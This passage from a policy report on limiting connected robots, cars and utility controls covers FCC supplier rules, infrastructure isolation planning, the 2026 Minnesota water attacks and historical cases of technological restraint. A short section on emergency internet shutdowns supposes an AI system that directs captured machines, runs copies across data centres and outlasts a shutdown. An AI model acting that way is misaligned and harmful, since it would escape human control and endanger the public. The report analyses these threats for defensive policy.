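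Early enforcement of this kind suggests that officials can catch a forbidden chip inside another firm's product. But manufacturers can't look up every chip they must avoid, because the list covers the named firms' subsidiaries and affiliates, and nobody has published a complete register of those that make components. Huawei's own 2023 filing left out HiSilicon. A firm could hide its role by moving chip production to an affiliate nobody has identified, and inspectors would have to trace the ownership before acting. The rule also applies only to firms on the list, so an American robot may contain a chip from a foreign robot maker that the list doesn't name.

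### Turning supplier rules into limits on exposure

The FCC already decides which models may enter the American market, so its approval system looks like a natural place to limit total exposure. The system currently doesn't limit how many units of an approved model can be sold. A regulator could cap the number of sales under each approval, or require a new review once a single channel reaches, say, 100,000 machines.

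The exemption process already collects some of the information this would take. A foreign maker can ask the Department of War for a *conditional approval*, which takes its robot off the Covered List. According to Steptoe's guide, the applicant must supply a full list of parts, identify who is responsible for software updates and name any single points of failure in its supply chain. Officials could also ask how many machines each update server reaches and whether someone independent checks the updates.

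The process currently also serves to promote US manufacturing. Applicants must submit a timed plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States, including the investment and hiring they expect. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists approvals for a Californian floor-cleaning robot and for an entire class of guided factory vehicles from T-Robotics, a South Korean company. Some router approvals have end dates in 2028, but Steptoe mentions no cap on the number of units for any product. A company's promise to manufacture in the United States does not reduce what a hijacker could gain from its robots.

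Restricting equipment by its exposure rather than its origin might require a new law. The existing law requires a finding of unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety, and agencies have so far defined their newer categories by where the equipment is made. They could try to define one by exposure instead, such as robots of any origin whose updates all come from one server. American manufacturers would probably challenge such a finding, and it is unclear whether courts would uphold it.

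Three smaller amendments to the other rules would reduce the share of machines that one intrusion can reach, though none would cap the total number. The annual declarations for cars could state how many vehicles each maker can update at once, which would let officials see when one update channel reaches most of the traffic in a city. Lithuania could extend its remote-access ban to cover every maker and groups of small installations that share a controller, but plant owners would then lose remote repairs from makers they trust. The Cyber Resilience Act could require an independent signature on updates for machines strong enough to hurt someone.

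### Chinese robots, protectionism and rivals

The case for selecting suppliers rests largely on China's position in the market. Vermeer and colleagues note that many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese and receive public resources from the Chinese government. They argue that if these firms dominated the market, the United States would depend on them for a technology with both civilian and military uses. China might then be able to use large numbers of robots in American homes and workplaces for spying, sabotage and cyberattacks. Their suggested responses include securing supply chains, taking a larger part in setting robot standards, building up domestic industry, and monitoring Chinese investment in American robot firms.

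The case for keeping out a dangerous supplier is stronger for robots than for cars or routers, because a country that acts before most people own a robot will have little to replace later. It gives weaker support to the FCC's rule, which also bars new South Korean and German robots unless they get an exemption. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the rules formally apply to every country but are widely understood to target China.

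One practical advantage of a broad rule is that a Chinese firm can't avoid it by moving final assembly to Vietnam. But it also protects American manufacturers from competitors who pose no special danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the robot rule as mainly a security measure and also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. The industry lobby CCIA (2026) wants rules aimed at identifiable threats, and puts the cost of the FCC's 2026 restrictions at $5.3 billion over five years.

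Protecting domestic manufacturers can make it harder to limit the total number of machines. Higher prices may slow the spread of robots for a few years, but the policy's stated aim is a large domestic industry. The agencies' finding on drones calls for an end to imports of new foreign models partly so that American firms can produce enough drones for both peacetime and wartime. If that succeeds, the country may end up with more drones than it would have bought from China, and with a domestic industry that has strong reason to oppose a cap.

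If rivals deploy freely, the value of one country's limits depends on which attack they are meant to stop. A hijacker could capture few robots on the streets of a country that has few vulnerable ones, whatever other countries do. The same limit would do little against an attack like the one on Dyn, which can come from devices anywhere in the world. Vermeer and colleagues do not study attacks by a rival's own robot army. Against those, a cap on civilian machines could even do harm by shrinking the industry that would supply the defence.

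A government that fears both hijackers and rivals therefore has reason to limit connections and divide update channels before it limits the number of robots, since separate channels needn't shrink the robot industry. It could also leave factories unrestricted at first. The American robot rule already exempts fixed industrial arms, which add much to a country's output but cannot leave the factory.

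## Can essential services be cut off from the network?

Waterworks, power companies and other essential services could also stay connected in normal times and cut their links only in an emergency. To do this, they need to be able to run in *isolation*, with their outside network connections cut. In May 2026 the US agency CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators to prepare for isolation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants them to be able to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier links will be unreliable. It also tells them to assume that attackers will already have some access to their *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

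CISA modelled its advice on the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which sets a target of three months. Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, told iTnews that it chose three months because a company can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but has to plan properly to last three months. The directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, is not a regulator and cannot enforce the target. Hutchison expects that operators will have to spend money to meet it.

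### Preparing to disconnect

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which CISA and other agencies helped to write, sets out the preparations step by step. A waterworks would first list the smallest set of systems that keeps water flowing, which would include its pump controllers but probably not its billing system. It would then identify its most critical customers, such as military bases, and work out how much water they need each day. A power company could cut off other customers to supply its most critical ones, but CISA's acting director told reporters that water systems are not designed to work that way.

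Next, the waterworks would trace every link to the outside, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and connections to other utilities. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. Even if the pump controllers have their own cables, staff might log in to them through accounts stored on the office network, so nobody could log in once the office was cut off. Shared clocks, security certificates and backup stores can cause similar problems. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in its summary of CISA's advice that repairs may also depend on a licensing server, a computer that confirms a customer's right to use a program.

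The waterworks would then give its pumps their own copies of these services and build points where staff can physically break the connection. The directorate warns against relying on software to keep networks apart. Settings that divide one set of cables into several virtual networks give little protection, and attackers may exploit the central programs that manage those settings. An isolation switch that someone can reprogram over the network has the same weakness as the machines behind it.

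Operators can cut the links in stages as a threat grows. In the directorate's example, a fictitious electricity company first stops staff from reaching the controls from home, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts all links between the controls and its other systems, then the less important links to other power companies, and finally all remaining links. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. It also needs to test the isolation of all its vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies.

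Isolation has risks of its own. Isolated systems miss security updates, outside specialists can't monitor them, and staff have to carry data in on USB sticks, which may be infected. Di Tizio and colleagues found much higher odds of compromise at firms that waited three months to update, but those firms stayed connected throughout. An isolated waterworks would probably be most vulnerable when it reconnected, especially if it had not installed the updates it missed.

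### Permanent separation

Some operators never connect their controls to a network. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, quotes Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who says he loves technology but has kept it out of his wastewater system because updating and securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. The drawback is that nobody can monitor or adjust the plant remotely.

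A *data diode* is a compromise between connection and separation. It lets data through only one way, for example by having a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a sensor at the other. A waterworks could send its tank levels to the office through a diode, and an attacker who took over the office could not send a command back, but the diode would also block remote repairs. Many programs rely on replies to their messages, and the directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by discarding those replies. Diodes suit machines that people want to monitor from a distance but rarely need to command, so they would not work for a delivery robot that needs new addresses all day.

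Even a plant permanently cut off from the network needs some way to receive new software. The directorate's 2025 document describes Stuxnet, from 2010, as the first malicious software to target operational technology. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and most analysts think it got in on a USB stick.

Manual controls protect against this kind of attack too, because software can't turn a valve that has only a handwheel. Geer supported S.79, a US Senate bill on analog and manual controls for the power grid. After the water attacks of July 2026, former CISA director Jen Easterly called for at least $3 billion in new federal cybersecurity grants. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that she wants waterworks to get part of the money, including for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regular drills.

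### The attacks on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. According to a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and some of the attacks degraded water operations. The FBI had seen the attacks only on controllers from two series of one Rockwell Automation product line. Dozens of towns were vulnerable at the same time because they had bought similar equipment. State officials had not identified the attackers by 30 July (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), though some security researchers suspected a group linked to Iran.

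In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the town drew on its water tower, which usually holds enough for two days. McLaughlin reports that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International, citing CBS News, reports that they restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Only McLaughlin's account is evidence that people could run the plant by hand, but in both accounts, the stored water gave them time.

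Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Staff disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites manually. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) reports that South St. Paul kept up normal service with what it called "established contingency procedures". The Hacker News (2026) reports that Maple Plain also maintained service, though it declared a local state of emergency to support its response. Only four Minnesota cities, including these three, had come forward publicly by the end of July, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), and it is less clear how well the other affected utilities coped. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed during the night, and officials briefly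 told residents to boil their water.

Earlier cases also suggest that manual work can keep a service going briefly. Ukrainian engineers isolated electricity substations by hand during Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016. According to iTnews, they were improvising rather than following a rehearsed plan.

An operator may be able to disconnect an essential service from the network but not keep it running afterwards. This happened in 2021 with the Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States. After attackers broke into its office computers, the company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution. The attackers did not need to reach the pipeline's controls to cause this shutdown, which left the East Coast with fuel shortages for a week.

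Simple limits on connection would probably have prevented many of the July attacks. McLaughlin reports that the attackers went for easy targets, such as controllers exposed to the open internet or still using their factory passwords. Operators could have changed the passwords and put the controllers behind a firewall without giving up remote monitoring. But many small towns have nobody to do this work, and the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. CISA has begun assessing how well individual operators could work in isolation. Even at 1,000 water systems a year, it would need more than 150 years to assess them all.

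### Working by hand for three months

The successes in Minnesota lasted hours or days, while the Australian target is three months. Lasting that long is largely a matter of having enough staff. Suppose a worker has to visit each of Plymouth's 16 affected sites every four hours, and each visit takes half an hour, including the drive. One round then takes eight hours of work, so two people have to be on duty at all times. Covering both positions for all 168 hours of the week takes more than eight people working 40 hours each. The town of Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators in total.

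A small town could borrow workers from its neighbours after a flood or a broken pump, but this is harder when an attack hits every town with the same controllers. The directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and specialist help, and advises them to settle in advance who gets priority. Running a whole country's services in isolation for three months would therefore be much harder than running one plant that way, and none of these cases comes close to testing it.

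Workers also have to know how to do the job. Automation removes the daily practice, and people who learned the work before automation eventually retire. If one in 20 of those remaining leaves each year and nobody trains replacements, about a third are left after 20 years. Geer describes how Beth Israel hospital in Boston went back to paper in 2002 when its computer network failed. Many of its doctors and nurses had presumably trained on paper. A hospital whose staff have only ordered drugs on a screen would need to print forms and have staff practise using them before it could do the same.

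For this reason, CISA recommends drills in which staff switch to manual operation, in addition to written plans. Drills cost money and can interrupt service, so managers may be tempted to skip them after a long period without incidents. Geer recommends regular manual work, which preserves skill better than an annual drill but gives up some of the savings from automation every day.

Some new machines would have no manual mode. A driver can take over a lorry whose automatic steering has failed, but not a driverless lorry built without a steering wheel. If a city replaced all its delivery drivers with such lorries, it would need both spare ordinary lorries and people who could drive them as a fallback. Limiting the number of driverless lorries could preserve both, for instance by requiring human drivers in ordinary lorries for a fifth of deliveries. In an emergency, those drivers could not deliver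 everything, but they might be able to deliver enough food and medicine.

### Intruders who are already inside

Cutting a link stops an attacker from sending new commands, but it doesn't remove software that the attacker has already installed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* quotes Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security firm Xage, as saying that attackers often get in well before any crisis response begins. He argues that isolation is not enough unless operators also have control inside their own networks. Greatwood has a commercial interest in this view, but the record supports it. According to McLaughlin, US officials have warned for years that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, hides in American infrastructure to keep access for a possible conflict.

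In September 2024, a ransomware attack on Arkansas City, Kansas, blacked out the screens that controlled the waterworks and left a ransom note, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026). The intruders had already been inside for three or four days. The city's only computer specialist took the plant off the internet, too late to keep them out, but the water supply was never affected because workers ran the plant by hand. The city paid $165,000 for legal and forensic help and new infrastructure, plus overtime.

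Those intruders were mainly after customers' personal data. An attacker who wanted to do physical damage could install a program that activates when the network connection is lost. The directorate asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely, in case malicious software acts before or after isolation. This requires spare equipment and tested backups stored offline. A backup made after the intruder got in may contain the same malicious software, so operators also need older copies that they know are clean.

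Rebuilding is practical for a waterworks with a few dozen controllers but would be much slower for a fleet of robots. If a technician needed an hour to wipe and reload each robot by cable, 1,000 technicians working eight hours a day would take more than three years to restore 10 million. In the meantime, the owners would have to keep the robots switched off and get the work done some other way.

Defensive software might catch an intruder sooner. McLaughlin describes a project at Vanderbilt University, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, that is training AI agents to defend waterworks' controls in real time. Such agents could help a town with no security staff, but they would also add software that attackers could take over.

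### Shutting off the internet in an emergency

If operators can disconnect when they need to, perhaps the technology doesn't have to be limited beforehand. A government could let robots and connected cars spread freely, and order network companies to shut off the internet if someone began to seize the machines.

The order to disconnect would have to come in time. The Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes, so even a utility that needed half an hour to go through its five stages would have been too slow. AI systems that find flaws quickly may shorten the warning further, and a patient attacker who had captured the machines long before would give none. Shutting off the network once the attack began would stop the attacker from changing the plan, but the machines would still follow the instructions they already had. Robots with an advanced AI on board could also coordinate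 by short-range radio.

Shutting down the internet would help somewhat against an AI system by separating copies in different data centres and cutting them off from the people and machines they were directing. But a copy in a data centre with its own generators would keep running. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no single switch, so a worldwide shutdown would need many governments and companies to act together. If only one country shut down its networks, the AI could still work from others, and satellite links might still reach machines in that country.

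A shutdown would also cut off everything else that uses the network. On 8 July 2026, a nationwide outage at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted calls and data for millions of users. It also disrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria. Defenders would lose their means of coordination too. During the July water attacks, an industry group arranged a call to pass on government intelligence to about 400 members, which would have been hard without telephones or the internet. A head of state attempting a coup could also use the power to order a shutdown to silence opponents, while the army kept its own radios.

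Because a shutdown is so costly, officials would hesitate to order one on weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown costs $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if the threat is real. Comparing expected costs alone, officials should order it once they think the chance of a real attack is above 1 per cent. If preparing essential services for isolation cut the cost to $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent, which officials would probably reach much earlier in the attack. An emergency shutdown therefore works better alongside advance limits than as a replacement for them, because the preparations that make it cheaper, such as physical cut-off points, local copies of shared services and working manual controls, themselves limit how deeply a service depends on the network.

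Those preparations also protect only the operators that make them. CI Fortify is for infrastructure companies, and households are not expected to make isolation plans for their appliances. A power company that had cut all its own network links would still have to supply whatever power its customers' appliances drew, so isolation would not prevent the appliance attacks that Soltan and colleagues simulated.

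## What happened when societies deliberately held a technology back?

An isolation plan leaves the machines in place, and operators can reconnect them once the danger passes. Some societies have gone further and given up a technology that worked, or kept it from spreading. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas calls this restraint, which he defines as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. The case closest to connected machines is that of the Netherlands and Germany, which withdrew voting computers even though their elections already relied on the software.

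### Voting computers in the Netherlands

Dutch law allowed voting machines from 1965, and the government promoted electronic ones from 1994, according to *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009). Local authorities liked them because they gave quick results and needed fewer polling stations. By the late 1990s, 95 per cent of voters were using machines, according to *Netherlands*, a case study by NDI, an American institute that supports democracy abroad.

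Hardly anyone asked how to check the results. The 1997 rules required the machines to survive power cuts and operators' mistakes, but did not cover recounts. One institute tested the machines, and its reports and the machines' source code were secret. The machines kept no paper record of each vote, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the totals matched what voters had chosen.

The most common model, from the Dutch company Nedap, ran on software but was not networked. Its program was stored on replaceable chips, and officials carried each machine's results to a central office on a memory module. An attacker therefore needed physical access to the machines or had to tamper with the supply of chips, which is much harder than sending a bad update to a fleet of cars.

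In 2006 a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" borrowed one of these voting machines from a local authority and bought two more from another. Within about a month it had written new software for them, including a version that misreported the results. In *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe this work and conclude that anyone with brief access to a machine before an election could control its results almost undetectably. One key fitted all 8,000 machines in the country, and the group ordered a hundred copies online for less than two euros each. The group had also claimed that the machine could play chess, and when the head of the firm that supplied the software asked for proof, the group programmed it to do so. This showed the public that the machine was an ordinary computer that would run whatever program was installed on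 it.

The group had an obvious interest in finding flaws, but in Princeton CITP's *Dutch E-Voting System Has Problems Similar to Diebold's* (2006), a researcher who had studied an American voting machine called the Dutch problems "strikingly similar" to those his team had reported.

The group presented its findings on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election. The responsible minister had the machines sealed and their chips replaced with ones that nobody could reprogram. Jacobs and Pieters call the new chips a questionable solution, presumably because an attacker could still swap the whole chip.

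The first machines to be withdrawn were withdrawn for a different reason, ballot secrecy. The group had also shown that someone several metres away could pick up radio signals from the Nedap machine and learn something about how a person was voting. The intelligence service then found a much worse leak in a touch-screen model made by Sdu and used in Amsterdam. The election law required a secret ballot but had few provisions for checking the count, so the minister had clearer grounds to act on secrecy. Three weeks before the election, he suspended approval of the Sdu machines, which affected about 10 per cent of voters. Some districts received spare Nedap machines and others went back to paper. Jacobs and Pieters add that the group's threats of legal action played a major part.

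The interior ministry still maintained that security was acceptable apart from the secrecy problem. It argued that in a proportional system, altering a small number of votes would not greatly affect the result. That argument is reasonable if someone tampers with one or two machines, but weak if the flaw is in software that all the machines share. The Dutch lower house has 150 seats, so a seat takes about 0.67 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent of voters use the same model, a program that moves one vote in 135 to a favoured party on every machine gains that party about one seat.

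Two official commissions reported in 2007. The first found that the government had too little expertise and depended too much on outside firms to run elections. The second, the Election Process Advisory Commission, argued in *Voting with confidence* (2007) that paper ballots were preferable because people can understand and check them. It also wanted to avoid the problems of counting by hand, so it proposed that voters choose on a machine, check the ballot it printed and put that ballot in a box for a separate device to count. It rejected machines that store an electronic vote and print a copy, because officials would still have to rely on the software to store votes correctly.

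The Dutch government withdrew the rules that allowed voting machines in October 2007, but the compromise of using ballot printers proved impractical. A prototype with enough shielding to stop radio leaks weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of printers individually. Scanning hand-marked ballots was ruled out because Dutch ballot papers list too many candidates to fit in standard scanners. In May 2008 the government settled on paper for the near future. Its last proposal was to let polling staff type the paper votes into a machine for counting, but parliament rejected it. The regional water boards cancelled an online election the same year after a security review found further flaws.

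Jacobs sat on the second commission, and Pieters later worked on electronic voting at the ministry, so their history is partly an insiders' account, but the commission's own report confirms what they say about its reasoning. The ministry had meant to replace the voting machines with better ones. Those didn't work, which left only paper and helps explain why the withdrawal lasted.

In June 2016 the Dutch lower house voted down a bill to revive electronic voting, according to an update to a post on cyberwar.nl (2015). Voters had used paper ballots for eight years by then, but software still added up the regional and national totals. In early 2017 a security expert said on television that someone could manipulate this software if officials ran it on an old computer with an internet connection. The interior minister announced a return to "good old paper" and also mentioned possible Russian interest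 in the election, DutchNews.nl (2017) reported. Officials would count by hand and phone in the results, which would probably delay them, according to NL Times (2017). An opposition party asked why the minister had noticed the weakness only six weeks before the vote.

Paper voting has now lasted 18 years. The government is planning a smaller ballot paper that machines could eventually count, and hopes to use it in the 2029 European election. Voters would still mark paper, so officials could check the machine counts against the ballots.

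### The German judgment

About two million Germans used Nedap voting machines in the federal election of 2005, and two voters challenged the result. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that using them had been unconstitutional. The court reasoned that elections pass power from the people to parliament, so each citizen must be able to check the essential steps without expert knowledge. People can watch paper ballots go into the box and come out again, but neither voters nor officials could see whether the Nedap machines had stored the votes correctly.

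The court also reasoned that rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while an error or manipulation in voting software is hard to see and can affect every device that runs it. One person may therefore achieve a lot with little effort. Geer makes the same point about shared ways of failing.

German officials had tested a sample machine and approved the design, and they argued that these and other precautions made fraud no more likely than with paper. The court answered that such measures could not make up for the loss of public checks. Publishing the source code wouldn't have been enough either, because only specialists could evaluate it and they would do so long before polling day. Speed didn't justify the machines, since the constitution doesn't require a result shortly after the polls close and paper counts usually produce a provisional one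 within hours.

The court struck down the ordinance that set the technical requirements for voting machines, but it left the voting-machine law in force and did not ban computers from polling stations. A machine would still be lawful if, for example, it printed each vote for the voter to check and kept the printout for a recount. A judge stressed that the ruling did not exclude digital voting for good, according to DW's *E-Voting Judgment* (2009). The 2005 result stood because there was no evidence of errors.

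In practice, the machines disappeared anyway. *Voting machines*, a page from Germany's federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), gives 2005 as the last federal election in which they were an option. A machine that produces paper for people to check loses some of its advantage over paper alone, and German demand had never been strong. Mechanical voting machines had failed to catch on decades earlier because they cost too much for the little time they saved.

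The Netherlands and Germany both acted without proof of fraud. In the Netherlands, a demonstration on a real machine was enough to start the withdrawal, much as Ruter's test of its Yutong bus led to stricter purchasing rules. The German test would be harder to apply to robots, since an owner can't check a robot's software by looking at it. But an owner can check that a switch cuts the power, or that a machine has no hands, and a law could require visible safeguards like these.

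### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies used them heavily in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power in 1603, brought gunmaking under central control, required official permission for orders and bought few guns themselves. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan gave up the weapon, with production dwindling and warriors returning to the sword for more than two centuries.

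Perrin thought this was possible partly because Japan was hard to invade, so its rulers didn't need to keep up with foreign armies. He also thought the limit suited the people who enforced it. Japan had a large warrior class whose status rested on swordsmanship, and a peasant with a little training could shoot a swordsman from a distance.

Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside full of guns, which villagers used to shoot or frighten off the animals that ate their crops. Officials registered and licensed these guns, and regional lords kept arsenals. Japan also fought few wars after the 1630s, so demand for new military guns would probably have fallen even without restrictions.

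Critics of the claim that Japan gave up guns have the better evidence on how many there were, which makes Japan an example of licensing rather than abolition. Villagers could own guns as farm tools, and they rarely used them against one another or the government. The arrangement was no longer worth keeping once American warships arrived in 1853. Rival lords and the shogunate hurried to buy modern weapons, and the shogunate fell in 1868. A country that limits its own networked, reprogrammable technology faces the same difficulty if a foreign army can exploit the resulting military weakness.

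### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, up to eight times a day, to find out whether residents would get used to the booms. About a quarter of those surveyed said they could not live with them, and thousands of people complained. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over land without special permission.

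The ban on supersonic flight over land needed little enforcement. Supersonic airliners are expensive, only a few manufacturers could attempt to build one, and people on the ground would hear the sonic boom from any illegal flight. The Anglo-French Concorde, the only Western model to carry paying passengers, crossed the Atlantic at full speed and slowed down near the coast. Over land, passengers could fly on ordinary jets, which took a few hours longer.

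It is unclear how much the ban itself held back supersonic airliners. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and airlines put only 14 into service before retiring the last in 2003. But the ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where a supersonic airliner might have found more customers.

The rule outlasted Concorde by more than twenty years. In January 2025 an experimental jet from the American company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. That June the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The rule was vulnerable because it limited speed, while the harm came from noise, so it applied to quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones. A cap on all connected machines would be open to the same complaint, since it would also restrict machines that nobody could misuse remotely.

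### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, though it never passed a law to suspend approvals. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. They cited uncertainty about effects on health and the environment, and the public was already suspicious of food regulators after the mad cow disease crisis.

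The approval system enforced the restraint, because a company couldn't lawfully sell a new GM seed without an approval decision. Laboratories could also detect modified DNA in a shipment. Farmers had conventional seed to fall back on, and many European shoppers didn't want GM food. The restraint was much looser where demand was strong. European farms kept importing large quantities of previously approved GM soya for animal feed.

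The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU introduced its labelling and tracing rules and approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004, which ended the moratorium after nearly six years. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that several countries' national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them.

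Most of Europe still did not grow GM crops after the moratorium ended. Since 2015, EU law has let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them have done so. These bans are easier to defend legally than the moratorium because governments adopted them openly. The trade agreement behind the ruling covers food, plant and animal health, so it would not directly apply to robots, but a regulator that delayed applications for new models without announcing it would risk a similar complaint.

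### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. In return, those members are promised access to civil nuclear technology, and the five commit to negotiating disarmament.

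Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons depends mainly on tracking uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs several kilograms of suitable material, which takes large plants to produce, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that none goes missing from civil sites. They can miss undeclared sites, as they did in Iraq before 1991. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept agreements that give inspectors wider access.

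India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But most countries have kept their commitment not to build nuclear weapons, partly because many of those able to build one rely on an American promise of protection instead. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

Limiting who may hold a technology does not limit how much of it exists. The number of nuclear warheads kept growing after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all in two countries. The American rules on foreign robots and cars have the same weakness. Software is also much harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but anyone with a malicious update can copy it easily and leave the original in place.

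### What the lasting cases share

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but held back because the harm would mainly fall on others. Japan hardly fits that definition, because the shoguns were protecting themselves. The Dutch local authorities fit better, though they gave up their machines under orders. A limit on connected machines would also have to overcome the temptation to benefit from a technology at others' expense.

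Four conditions recur in the five cases: few producers, violations that others can see, a working substitute and weak commercial demand. Connected machines meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Where it helped | How connected machines compare |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Two firms made most Dutch voting computers, and few could build a supersonic airliner | Many firms make devices, though one maker's server may update a whole fleet |
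| Visible violations | Sonic booms are audible, and a voting computer stands in a public polling station | Inspectors can see hands, weapons or a missing steering wheel, but not altered software or a well-hidden radio |
| A working substitute | Paper ballots, slower aircraft and conventional seed did the same job | Good where people still work by hand, but it fades as skills and old equipment disappear |
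| Weak commercial demand | Airlines bought few Concordes, and many Europeans avoided GM food | Strong and growing for cars and robots, weaker for remote control of machines that seldom need it |

Having a substitute seems to have mattered most in the voting case. Jacobs and Pieters explain the campaign's success with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have *confidence* in a system when they don't consider any alternative to it, and they *trust* it when they have compared the risks and chosen it. Dutch voters had confidence in their machines for years. By insisting on calling the machines "computers" and contrasting them with paper, the campaign made people compare the two, and they preferred paper. They could make the comparison because everyone remembered how to vote with a pencil. If a city had scrapped its last ordinary lorries, the only alternative to driverless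 ones would be shortages in the shops.

Voting computers were also unusually easy to give up. The Election Process Advisory Commission noted that the Netherlands holds about one election a year, so the equipment stood idle most of the time. The buyers were public bodies that the government could instruct, and a slow count took them only an evening. A warehouse, by contrast, uses its robots every day and would lose money from the first hour without them. People who would lose out from limits on such machines are likely to resist much harder than Dutch local officials did.

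Low demand is not essential to holding a technology back, since several governments badly wanted nuclear weapons and still gave up the attempt. They faced inspections, threats and offers of protection that few countries would use to limit household robots. The other conditions can't be ranked from only five cases, because four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them.

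The known cases are also biased towards success, because a law that still stands is easier to find than a ban that everyone ignored, which may survive only as a line in an archive. Suppose societies tried to restrain 100 technologies and 20 of the attempts lasted. If historians noticed 18 of those 20 but only 16 of the 80 failures, restraint would appear to succeed 53 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. A few failures are famous. The Church banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, for example, but European armies kept using them. Nobody knows how many other attempts failed, or how many of those met all four conditions.

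Historians may also miss successes, because a technology that people declined to develop at all may leave no trace. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. It can be hard to tell whether people held a technology back or it was simply inferior. Drivers' attitudes could explain why early electric cars lost to petrol cars, but the electric cars also had poor batteries. The count also depends on when it is made, because restraints that seem lasting can later end. A list of lasting restraints made in 2024 would probably have included the American ban on supersonic flight.

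These gaps make it unsafe to estimate the odds that a limit on connected machines would last. The cases are more useful for choosing where to begin. Prison doors, police robots and the pumps at a waterworks resemble voting computers in that public bodies buy them and people can still do the work another way. Full-size humanoid robots offer a different opportunity because sales are still small and few businesses depend on them. Privately owned connected cars meet almost none of the conditions, so a cap on their numbers would be the hardest limit to keep in force. Drivers would give up less under a rule that separates a car's radio from its throttle, because they could keep both.

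## What does holding back connected technology cost?

Limiting connected machines deprives people of the benefits of using them. Economists have estimated that loss in dollars for mobile phones, which reached American customers years late, and safety researchers have estimated it in lives for driverless cars. A government that waits until the machines are in use and then orders their removal faces different costs, which can be larger.

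### Mobile phones that arrived late

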